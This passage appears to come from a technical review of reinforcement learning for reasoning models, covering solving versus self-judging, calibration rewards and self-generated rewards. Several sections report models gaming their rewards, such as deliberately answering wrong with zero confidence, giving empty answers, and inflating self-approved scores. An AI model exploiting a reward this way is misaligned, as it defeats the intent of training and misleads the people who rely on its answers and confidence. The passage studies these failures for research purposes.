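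Some of the remaining disagreement comes from different baselines. Damani and colleagues started from a base model, while Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary post-trained ones, which may already have been overconfident. Several of the reasoning models also learned partly or wholly by imitating another model's reasoning, so their good calibration doesn't show how a correctness reward affects it. A direct test would be to train one model with a correctness reward until it reasons at length, and measure its confidence with and without that reasoning at each stage.

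A model that states its confidence more accurately will not necessarily refuse more questions. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of whether models decline questions they should not answer, in which training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining. A model loses reward when it refuses to answer, but not when it states its confidence.

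## Do solving and judging compete for the same capacity?

Solving and judging don't seem to compete for a fixed capacity in the language models tested so far. If they did, training a network on one task should harm the other, but training a model only to judge often makes it better at solving. Competition should also do less harm in larger networks, which have room for both tasks, and updates to the shared weights for one task should partly undo those for the other. The evidence on these two predictions is thinner, but it doesn't favour competition either.

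### Policies and value estimates

Researchers met a similar problem in reinforcement learning before language models. Many algorithms train a policy, which chooses actions, together with a *value function*, which estimates how much reward the policy will collect from its current state $s$:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps later, and the discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm uses these estimates to identify which actions turned out better than expected.

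The policy and the value function often share one network and differ only in their output layers. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) notes that features learned for one task can help with the other, but updates for one can also interfere with the other. Sharing also forces both tasks to reuse data equally often. In the paper's tests on video games, however, the policy needed only one pass over each batch of data, while extra training on value estimates kept helping up to about six passes.

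Their method separates the two tasks in time. In the policy phase, the policy and the value function train in separate networks. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network also learns to predict values through an extra output, while a penalty discourages changes in its choice of actions:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\pi(s) - \hat V(s))^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

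The first term is the error in the predicted values relative to the target $\hat V(s)$. The second measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy just before the phase, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The method needed less experience to learn than PPO, the standard algorithm, in nearly all of 16 games. It did worse when the auxiliary phases came too often, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to interference with the policy.

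Two networks have about twice as many weights as one, so extra capacity could have explained the improvement. But a single-network version, built to save memory, performed almost as well when value updates were kept from changing the shared layers during the policy phase. Most of the benefit therefore came from controlling when each task changed the shared weights rather than from having more weights.

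*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) identifies another problem with sharing. Two levels of the game Ninja begin in equivalent positions, where the best move is to go right. But a standard agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, and it earns 10 points only at the end. If rewards are discounted by 1% per step, for example, the first position is worth about 7.9 points and the second about 6.1. To predict this difference, the network has to recognise the level, perhaps by its background colour. A policy that shares the features used to do this may then depend on the background and fail on new levels.

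Raileanu and Fergus report that agents with entirely separate policy and value networks made no progress on many of the games, because updates from the policy's own objective are too sparse and noisy to teach the policy network useful features. They therefore trained the policy network to predict advantages as well. An advantage compares an action with the policy's usual behaviour, so it depends less on the length of the level than a value estimate does. *DNA* (2022) also trains separate policy and value networks, then transfers knowledge from the value network to the policy network. Both designs limit interference between the two tasks while still letting one help the other.

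A value estimate is only a limited analogy for a written verdict. It predicts future reward, averaged over everything the policy might do next. The network produces it from the same input as the action, so both outputs depend on the same internal features. A verdict concerns a finished answer and follows a different prompt, which lets the network process solving and judging differently. The model also writes its verdict as text, so it can use many of the skills it uses to write solutions. GRPO has no value function, so interference between the policy and the value function cannot occur in language models trained with it.

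### Training a model only to judge

The strongest evidence against the idea that solving and judging compete for a fixed capacity comes from rewarding a model only for its verdicts and then testing how well it solves problems. Chen and colleagues did this with the three Qwen2.5 models that they had also trained only to solve, having each model judge its own answers to mathematics problems.

Both kinds of training used the same number of steps and the same batch size. The table shows average accuracy and response length when the models solved problems from six mathematics benchmarks.

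| Model | Accuracy, solving-only | Accuracy, judge-only | Tokens, solving-only | Tokens, judge-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Judge-only training gave about the same average accuracy as solving-only training, with much shorter responses, but there were large differences on some benchmarks. On AIME25, the 7-billion-weight model solved 11.7% of problems after judge-only training and 18.1% after solving-only training, a difference of about two of the benchmark's 30 problems. On AMC, another competition set, it solved 59.7% after judge-only training and 65.3% after solving-only training.

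It is unclear whether the judge-trained model's shorter responses explain its weakness on hard problems. On AIME25, its responses averaged 1,369 tokens, compared with 6,397 for the solving-trained model. The difference in length was about as large on AIME24, but there the judge-trained model scored higher, with 19.4% against 16.3%.

The comparison doesn't include the untrained models, so similar scores could also mean that neither kind of training achieved much. A separate test used a majority vote over the smallest model's answers on four benchmarks. Average accuracy was 23.1% before training, 23.4% after solving-only training and 25.1% after judge-only training. Judge-only training therefore improved solving in this model, but solving-only training barely did, so solving-only training is an easy standard to match.

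Training a model to judge probably improves its solving partly because judging gives it practice at solving. Models often check an answer by solving the problem again, so rewarding correct verdicts also reinforces calculations that lead to the right result. Solving doesn't give the same practice at judging, because the model can reach a right answer without rejecting a wrong one. Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a model trained to judge notices its own mistakes earlier. In their test with planted mistakes, this model recovered more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve.

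Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a vision-language model they trained as a judge. They report that its average score on 26 benchmarks rose from 54.28 to 57.38, a gain of 3.1 points, or 5.7% in relative terms. The average excludes two benchmarks on operating a computer and includes two that measure judging.

With the judging benchmarks excluded and the same reasoning prompt used throughout, the average score was 53.7 for the untrained model, 56.4 after judge-only training and 56.7 after solving-only training. Judge-only training gave about nine tenths of the improvement that solving-only training did, with fewer training examples. Rewarding only the correct output format raised the score to 54.0, so most of the gain from judge-only training came from learning which response was better.

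Wang and colleagues think comparing responses also taught the model to look at images more carefully. This would fit its improvement on visual perception tests, where format training alone had not helped. Judging and solving improved together for about the first 200 training steps. After that, judging fluctuated, while solving peaked near step 350 and then declined. The researchers suggest overfitting to the judging data as a possible cause. Competition between the two abilities could also explain the decline, but it came after both had improved in the same network.

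Training only on solving made several models worse at judging. But if the two abilities shared a fixed capacity, training on judging should also have made the models worse at solving, and in these results it did not.

### Does the harm shrink in larger networks?

When Yu and colleagues trained two small networks only to solve problems, just the smaller one became a worse judge overall, which fits the prediction about size. However, the reward for solving also acted on the networks' verdicts, so incentives could have caused that harm.

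Chen and colleagues' results in language models point in the opposite direction. They trained models on each task alone and on both tasks, either combining the two in every update or alternating between phases of solving and judging. The table shows the average solving accuracy after each kind of training, minus the accuracy after solving-only training.

| Model | Judging only | Both in every update | Alternating phases |
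|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.5 points | +0.9 points | +2.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.0 points | 0.0 points | +0.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 points | −1.7 points | +1.4 points |

Combining solving and judging helped the smallest model and hurt the largest, whereas competition for capacity should have hurt the smallest most. The largest model may have done worse because it gained more from practice at solving and had to give up some of that practice. The differences are small enough to be chance variation between training runs, and the experiment covers only mathematics and one family of models with up to 7 billion weights.

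The 7-billion-weight model also did better with alternating updates than with solving-only training. The number of weights was the same, so a lack of room for both tasks can't explain the loss from combined updates. As in the video games, the timing of the updates seems to have mattered. Wang and colleagues also found that mixing the two kinds of data gave a lower solving score (55.5) than training on either alone, while training first on solving and then on judging gave a higher one (57.5).

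### Do the two tasks pull the weights in opposite directions?

For each task, the gradient shows how a small change in every weight would affect the training loss. Researchers often measure conflict between two tasks by the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert \, \lVert g_2 \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that both tasks require the same change, 0 means that the changes are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. If this measure detects harmful competition, networks with more negative values during training should end up with worse combined performance.

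*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-Off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) tested that assumption in 93 training runs, using image understanding and image generation rather than solving and judging. One small network learned both to draw 5-by-5 grids of coloured cells from descriptions and to answer questions about them, such as the colour of a cell. The main experiment took 63 runs, covering every combination of seven ways of merging the two tasks' gradients, three data mixtures and three random seeds.

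Conflict early in training barely predicted the final average of the two accuracies. Jiang and colleagues give the strongest rank correlation as 0.145, ignoring sign, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But their main plot shows a correlation of −0.198 for the magnitude of conflict, and both could be chance. One of the network's layers showed a clearer relation (−0.36), though a result like this is less surprising when researchers test many measures. Training loss at the same stage predicted the final average better (−0.42).

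Gradient alignment can be a misleading measure. The method with the most closely aligned gradients, with an average cosine of 0.12, had the lowest accuracy at understanding, 39%. Another method never learned to generate a correct grid, yet its cosine was about the same as in ordinary training.

The researchers also removed conflict directly. At each update, they subtracted part of the generation gradient $g_g$ that lay along the understanding gradient $g_u$:

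$$g_g' = g_g - \alpha\,\frac{g_g \cdot g_u}{\lVert g_u \rVert^2}\, g_u$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ changes nothing, and setting $\alpha = 1$ removes all overlap between the two gradients. Full removal lowered average accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, much less than the 3.7-point spread between random seeds.

This experiment had hardly any conflict to remove, since the conflict's average magnitude was 0.005 on a scale that runs to 1. The networks were also tiny, with 3.2 to 6.7 million weights. The study therefore can't show that strong conflict would be harmless, or that solving and judging don't conflict in a language model. It does show that a negative cosine alone would be poor evidence of a tradeoff.

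### Where checking happens inside a network

A network can contain everything it needs to detect an error and still miss it, because the information reaches the wrong place. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf et al., 2025) found this in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. The models judged whether worked solutions to short word problems were valid. Each problem required adding two single-digit numbers, such as 5 + 8.

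A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Components of these layers called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. To find the parts responsible for verdicts, the researchers looked for internal values that would change the verdict if copied from the model's run on a text with an error into its run on a text without one. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce the models' verdicts.

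Many of these connections involved what Bertolazzi and colleagues call *consistency heads*, attention heads that compare the digits of the sum with the digits of the final answer. They help the model detect an error when a solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 but concludes that Jane has 13 apples, because the two numbers differ. If the solution states 16 both times, the numbers match and the model usually misses the error. Qwen2.5-1.5B classified only about 12% of test pairs correctly when the wrong solution repeated its error this way.

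The same models could all calculate the correct sum, but they checked for consistency in their middle layers, and the correct sum became readable only in higher layers. Information moves upward through the layers, so the sum came too late for the check to use.

To connect calculation to checking, the researchers took the internal state of Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 22, where it had calculated the sum, and added it to layer 1 at the next token. This raised its accuracy on repeated errors by around 81%, without much loss on the errors it could already detect. The weights did not change, so the model had enough capacity to calculate the sum and to use it for checking, but lacked a route from one process to the other.

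Writing can provide such a route. If a model writes out its calculation before giving a verdict, the result becomes input that the lower layers can use at the next token. The missing connection therefore matters most for immediate verdicts, the kind Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. Their findings also may not extend to larger models or harder problems.

Training for mathematics did not weaken these checks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model of the same size, correctly classified 99% of pairs in which the sum and the final answer disagreed, while the general model managed about 60%. The specialised model's training covered more than solving, but the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that solving and judging compete for a fixed capacity.

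In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained the model only to solve the puzzle, apart from a small reward for format. It learned to list attempts and label each one as working or not. For example, to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it rejected several combinations before accepting 40 × 14 / 20.

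Thirty-three of the model's 576 attention heads attended to the target number when an attempt succeeded. Switching off as few as three of them stopped the model from recognising correct attempts. This checking mechanism took up little of the network. Similar components were present before reinforcement learning, so training to solve had built on a mechanism the model already had.

But Countdown is a favourable case. The target is in the prompt, so the model can check an answer just by comparing two numbers, much as the consistency heads do. The labels also help the model decide when to stop searching, so rewarding it for solving problems also encourages accurate checks. Most problems don't come with a target, and checking their answers takes more than comparing numbers.

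### Signs of correctness in hidden states

A model may also have information about its errors that its verdicts don't reflect. Researchers look for this information with a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the network's hidden states (the numbers its layers pass on) to predict whether an answer is right. The simplest kind, a linear probe, only computes a weighted sum of those numbers.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answers of six reasoning models were right. They split each model's reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", labeled the intermediate answers right or wrong, and gave the probes the final layer's state at the end of each part. On problems like those used for training, the probes had an AUROC above 0.7 in nearly every test, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter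 model on AIME problems. Many of the best probes were linear.

The models did not make full use of this information. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as a probe was confident enough in an intermediate answer, the model used up to 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. Without early stopping, it often kept working after reaching an answer that its hidden states indicated was probably right.

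Damani and colleagues found a much weaker signal in the 7-billion-weight models they had trained only to solve. The table compares the AUROC of four ways to separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Linear probe of the final layer | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.52 |
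| Second model trained as a classifier | 0.66 | 0.78 |

After solving-only training, the network still contained information about whether its HotpotQA answers were correct. The probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens scored 0.72, while the probe scored only 0.55 because it failed to extract that information.

The two studies probably differ partly because they used different types of model. Zhang and colleagues' probe worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model, than on a reasoning model derived from the same base. They suggest that learning to reason at length strengthens the signal. Damani and colleagues' model wrote short responses on HotpotQA, where many examples also lacked the text needed to answer. Their probe did better on mathematics, which is closer to Zhang and colleagues' tests.

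A probe with a high AUROC may partly detect which problems are hard rather than which answers are wrong, since answers to hard problems are more often wrong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a probe predicted whether the next answer would be right with about 65% accuracy after only a tenth of the reasoning that led to it, compared with 79% at the end. The early accuracy may largely reflect difficulty. Probes also transferred poorly between subjects. With the 8-billion-weight Llama reasoning model, a probe trained on school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.82 on similar problems but 0.56 on logic puzzles.

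Training a network for both tasks tests capacity more directly than any probe does. When Damani and colleagues added a reward for accurate confidence, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA rose to 0.69, while its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after solving-only training. A network with 7 billion weights therefore had the capacity to judge its own answers much better with little or no loss in solving ability.

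## Can one reward ask for both right answers and accurate confidence?

One reward can score both correct answers and accurate confidence, and in theory the best policy under it loses no accuracy. In practice, models trained with such a reward have solved slightly fewer problems than models trained only to solve, and sometimes considerably fewer. The loss mostly disappears when the answer and the confidence earn separate rewards, so the cause is probably how training assigns the reward rather than limited network capacity.

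### A reward whose optimum has no tradeoff

Damani and colleagues start from the usual reward $c$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model also states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward subtracts the Brier score of that confidence:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

They call this method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

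If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Both halves of their theorem follow from the last form. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence is honest, meaning $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the best choice is the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, and one with a 30% chance has 0.09. Claiming certainty in the first answer would lower its expected reward to 0.40.

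A model could also get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Under this reward, doing so earns 0, which is less than any honest attempt with some chance of success earns on average.

### Penalties that make failure pay

The theorem does not hold for every penalty that favours honest confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard choice, the expected reward for an honest answer is

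$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

An answer with a 30% chance of being right then earns about −0.31, so deliberately answering wrong earns more. Doubling the weight of the Brier term can also have this effect, because an honest answer then earns $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half.

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty | Brier penalty counted double | Logarithmic penalty |
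|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues derive the general condition. Let $S(p,1)$ be the penalty for stating confidence $p$ when the answer is right, $S(p,0)$ the penalty when it is wrong, and $\lambda$ the reward for a right answer. More accurate answers always earn at least as much only if

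$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for all } p.$$

When a right answer and a wrong answer are given with the same confidence $p$, the Brier penalty for the right answer minus the penalty for the wrong one is $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1. With the logarithmic penalty, the difference is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite reward for right answers can always outweigh it.

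In a guessing game that tested this, Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to either predict the next draw or answer −1 with zero confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to answer −1 nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. With the Brier penalty, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

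With the same logarithmic penalty, accuracy did not collapse on HotpotQA, the set of questions about several paragraphs. It was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Even when a reward favours failure, a model may not learn to fail during training. In the guessing game, that strategy was easy to find because the prompt included the failing answer.

On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues took a model they had trained to solve problems, removed the correctness reward, and continued training with the Brier reward alone. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

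### The proof of a gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues seem to contradict the theorem. They found that GRPO made a model more overconfident on AIME problems, and they tried to prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration oppose each other when a model is overconfident.

For one problem, let $R(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence in that response. The model's accuracy is $A = E[R(y)]$ and its average confidence is $C = E[\phi(y)]$. The calibration objective is $-\ell(C, A)$, where the loss $\ell$ grows as confidence rises above accuracy. The proof assumes that the model is overconfident ($C > A$) and that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so $\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi) > 0$.

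1. The gradient of $A$ shifts probability towards right responses, and the gradient of $C$ shifts it towards confident ones.
2. The inner product of these two gradients equals $\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)$, which is positive. (The proof uses the Fisher metric, which measures a change in the weights by its effect on the model's output probabilities.) Raising accuracy therefore also raises confidence.
3. An overconfident model improves its calibration by lowering $C$, so the calibration gradient is $-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\nabla C$.
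4. The inner product of the accuracy and calibration gradients is therefore $-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)$, which is negative.

The third step holds accuracy fixed. The objective contains $A$, which depends on the same weights as $C$, but the derivation in the appendix differentiates only $C$. With the squared loss $(C-A)^2$ and both terms differentiated, the inner product becomes

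$$2(C-A)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\bigr].$$

The covariance equals $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ times the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, this difference is at most 1, and it is below 1 for any overconfident model. The inner product is then positive, so the two gradients are aligned. An overconfident model can therefore also become better calibrated by getting more answers right.

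Suppose a model gives two kinds of response equally often. Firm responses have 90% confidence and are right 60% of the time, while hedged ones have 70% confidence and are right 20% of the time. Average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 40%, a gap of 40 points. If the model shifts to 40% firm and 60% hedged responses, average confidence falls to 78% and accuracy falls to 36%, so the gap grows to 42 points. Comparing the new confidence with the old accuracy would give a gap of 38 points and make the shift look like an improvement.

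The proof also holds the confidence of each response fixed, so the model can lower its average confidence only by giving different responses. In the example, a model that writes its confidence as a separate number could keep its answers and state 60% and 20% instead, which would remove the gap without reducing accuracy. Damani and colleagues' theorem allows this change, so the two results do not contradict each other.

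Even the second step holds only if the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately. A network that shares its weights across all responses may not be able to do this, so its gradients could align or conflict for reasons the proof doesn't cover.

### Conflict on the way to the optimum

A conflict can still arise during training, because a theorem about the best policy does not describe the steps towards it. RLCR applies each response's total reward to all of its tokens, including the reasoning. The reasoning in a wrong solution can therefore get more credit when the stated confidence is modest than when it is high.

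The table shows a hypothetical group of four responses to one problem. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Damani and colleagues leave out the usual division by the standard deviation, so the table does too.

| Response | RLCR reward | Advantage under RLCR | Advantage from correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10% confidence | 0.19 | +0.35 | +0.75 |
| Wrong, 10% confidence | −0.01 | +0.15 | −0.25 |
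| Wrong, 10% confidence | −0.01 | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 90% confidence | −0.81 | −0.65 | −0.25 |

The RLCR update makes two wrong solutions, including their reasoning, more likely. This conflict ends once the model states 25% confidence for every response to this problem, which is accurate if it cannot tell them apart. The right answer then earns 0.44 and the wrong ones −0.06, so every wrong answer is again below average. But a training run has a limited number of steps, and the steps that reinforce wrong solutions do not help the model solve problems.

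The interference should be worst on hard problems. At the same confidence $q$, a right answer gets $2q$ more reward than a wrong one, which is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. When confidence is low, small differences in stated confidence can therefore affect the reward more than whether the answer is right.

Training may also stop short of honest confidence because the model rarely tries the right numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three untrained models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value earns $u_i$ compared with an average of $J$, the gradient on the value's score before normalisation is

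$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose the true chance that an answer is right is 50%, and the model chooses between stating 95% and 50% confidence. Training pushes the model towards stating 50% about 25 times more weakly if it does so in one of every hundred responses than if it does so in half of them.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted among a few frequently used confidence values without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then had the model imitate examples covering the full range of confidence before reinforcement learning. This improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers under five training methods, with similar accuracy. The poor confidence estimates therefore came partly from limited exploration of confidence values, which is separate from any conflict between solving and judging.

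### How much accuracy the combined reward costs

Three other teams have compared RLCR with solving-only training. Ma and colleagues compared them on mathematics. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, used mathematics and code, with three training runs for each method. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tested three models on mathematics. Each row of the table lists the solving-only result first and the RLCR result second.

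| Study | Model | Training task | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 |
| | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 60.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 |
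| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| | Qwen3-8B | Code | 58.1% → 55.3% | 0.18 → 0.08 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| | Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Mathematics | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |

RLCR improved calibration and lowered accuracy in every row. Most of the accuracy losses are small enough that each could be due to chance, but ten losses in the same direction are unlikely to be. Damani and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say the calibration term does not reduce accuracy, although the losses in their own results were all below one point.

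The 4.3-point deficit that Ma and colleagues report for RLCR is relative to their own method, which reached 60.8%. RLCR scored 3.9 points lower than solving-only training. The solving-only model also dropped to 57.4% when the prompt asked it to state a confidence, so the request alone can lower accuracy in a model that has not practised it. RLCR did include that practice, so the request is a weaker explanation for its lower score.

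Problem difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR lost 0.2 points on MATH-500, where the model solved about 90% of problems, but 9.7 points on the 2024 AIME problems, where solving-only training reached 42.5%. The larger loss on harder problems fits the weak signal for correctness at low confidence, though the AIME set has only 30 problems. Damani and colleagues' mathematics tests mostly used easier problems.

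Some apparent losses in solving ability come from how the model reports its answer. Damani and colleagues trained another version that first imitated written analyses of uncertainty. After training on mathematics, its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that first stage. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

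### Adding a term to the combined reward

RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's own method, keeps a single reward but asks for two confidences. The model states how sure it is of its reasoning, $c_r$, as well as of its answer, $q$. The method then subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} 0.4\,(q - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.15\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

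A right answer loses reward if the two confidences disagree, and a wrong answer loses reward for confidence in the reasoning behind it.

The extra term slightly changes the optimum. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the best policy now states about 47% confidence in the answer and 34% in the reasoning. The theorem still approximately holds, because confidence in the answer is never more than three percentage points too low and the answer most likely to be right still gets the highest reward.

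RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR on mathematics in all three models, and it recovered some of the lost accuracy. Its accuracy was 56.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 66.1% for Qwen3-8B and 56.7% for the Llama model, which is 0.3, 0.5 and 2.8 points below solving-only training, respectively.

The recovery in accuracy is less certain than the improvement in calibration. Lee and Lee tried six pairs of weights for the penalty on Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy ranged from 54.1% to 57.6% with no clear pattern. Two pairs did worse than RLCR, and another did better than solving-only training. The 1.7-point advantage over RLCR at the chosen weights could therefore be due to chance.

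### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), stops the confidence reward from acting on the solution. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The answer earns the usual correctness reward, while the confidence earns

$$-\left|\,q - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R + R)\right|,$$

where $R$ is the correctness of this answer and $\bar R$ is the share of right answers in its group. GRPO computes an advantage for each reward and applies it only to the matching tokens. In the group of four above, all three wrong solutions would become less likely, whatever their confidence.

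On five mathematics tests, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy, about the same as solving-only training. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128, down from 0.435 for the untrained model. RLCR had already lowered ECE to 0.139, so separating the two rewards mainly improved accuracy. When Ma and colleagues recombined the rewards but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

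Both kinds of token still depend on the same weights, so training the model's confidence can still change how it solves problems. But assigning the rewards to different tokens restored the model's accuracy, which suggests that the earlier loss came from incentives rather than a lack of capacity for both abilities.

DCPO's confidence reward has its own flaw because it uses absolute error, which can reward inaccurate confidence. Suppose 70% of a group's answers are right and the model can't tell which. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average distance from these targets is smallest at 0.85, although the accurate confidence is 0.70. Ma and colleagues' proof that the method gives accurate confidence assumes a scoring rule that rewards honesty, which absolute error does not.

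This may be one reason Fan and colleagues found weaker calibration when they retested DCPO. It kept its accuracy, scoring 72.2% on mathematics and 57.6% on code. But its ECE was 0.22 on mathematics, slightly worse than solving-only training, and 0.15 on code, about twice that of RLCR.

CREDO reads the model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, instead of rewarding a written number, and adjusts that probability directly to reduce its squared error. In one mathematics run, accuracy was 75.3% and expected calibration error was 0.094. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome differs from the model's confidence. Without this step, accuracy was 72.1%, about the same as DCPO's.

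CREDO also mixes the correctness of each answer with its group's average, which makes training more stable but pulls confidence towards the average for the problem. If the model solves a problem half the time and one of its answers has a 90% chance of being right, the best confidence for that answer is about 73%, with eight answers per group and equal weights.

*Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (Qiu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes ADPO, a method in which a model that works with images scores its own answers. The reward for scoring is the share of comparisons in which a right answer scores above a wrong one from the same group. When the researchers simply added this reward to the correctness reward, the model learned to give obviously wrong answers with very low scores.

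A model can earn more reward by giving an obviously wrong answer than by trying to solve the problem. For example, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average if it has a 30% chance of being right and its score wins half of its comparisons. An obviously wrong answer with the lowest score in the group earns 1, as long as another answer in the group is right.

ADPO therefore gives the answer and score tokens separate advantages, as DCPO does. On single attempts, the resulting model's accuracy was within half a point of the solving-only model's on three main tests. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, it got 62.4% against 62.2%. On MMMU, a broader test outside its training data, it was one point lower. Picking the highest-scored of eight answers raised its MathVista accuracy to 65.0%, compared with 62.9% for a majority vote among eight answers from the solving-only model.

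The improvement in judging on MathVista applied only to the model's own answers. When the ADPO model chose among eight answers from the solving-only model, it scored 60.5%, no better than the untrained model's 60.7%. The scores it gives to answers only rank them, so anyone who needs a probability would have to calibrate those scores first.

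## What happens when a model's own verdicts become its reward?

When a model's own verdicts set its reward, training can raise the reward while the answers get worse. Such training often improves solving at first, but the gains tend to level off or reverse. The most successful methods use information that the model can't change by approving more answers, such as true labels or a stronger judge.

### Two ways to raise the reward

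Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to problem $x$. An outside judge's scores do not depend on $\theta$, so training can raise the expected reward only by making approved answers more likely. If the same weights also produce the score $R_\theta(x,y)$, the gradient of the expected reward has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

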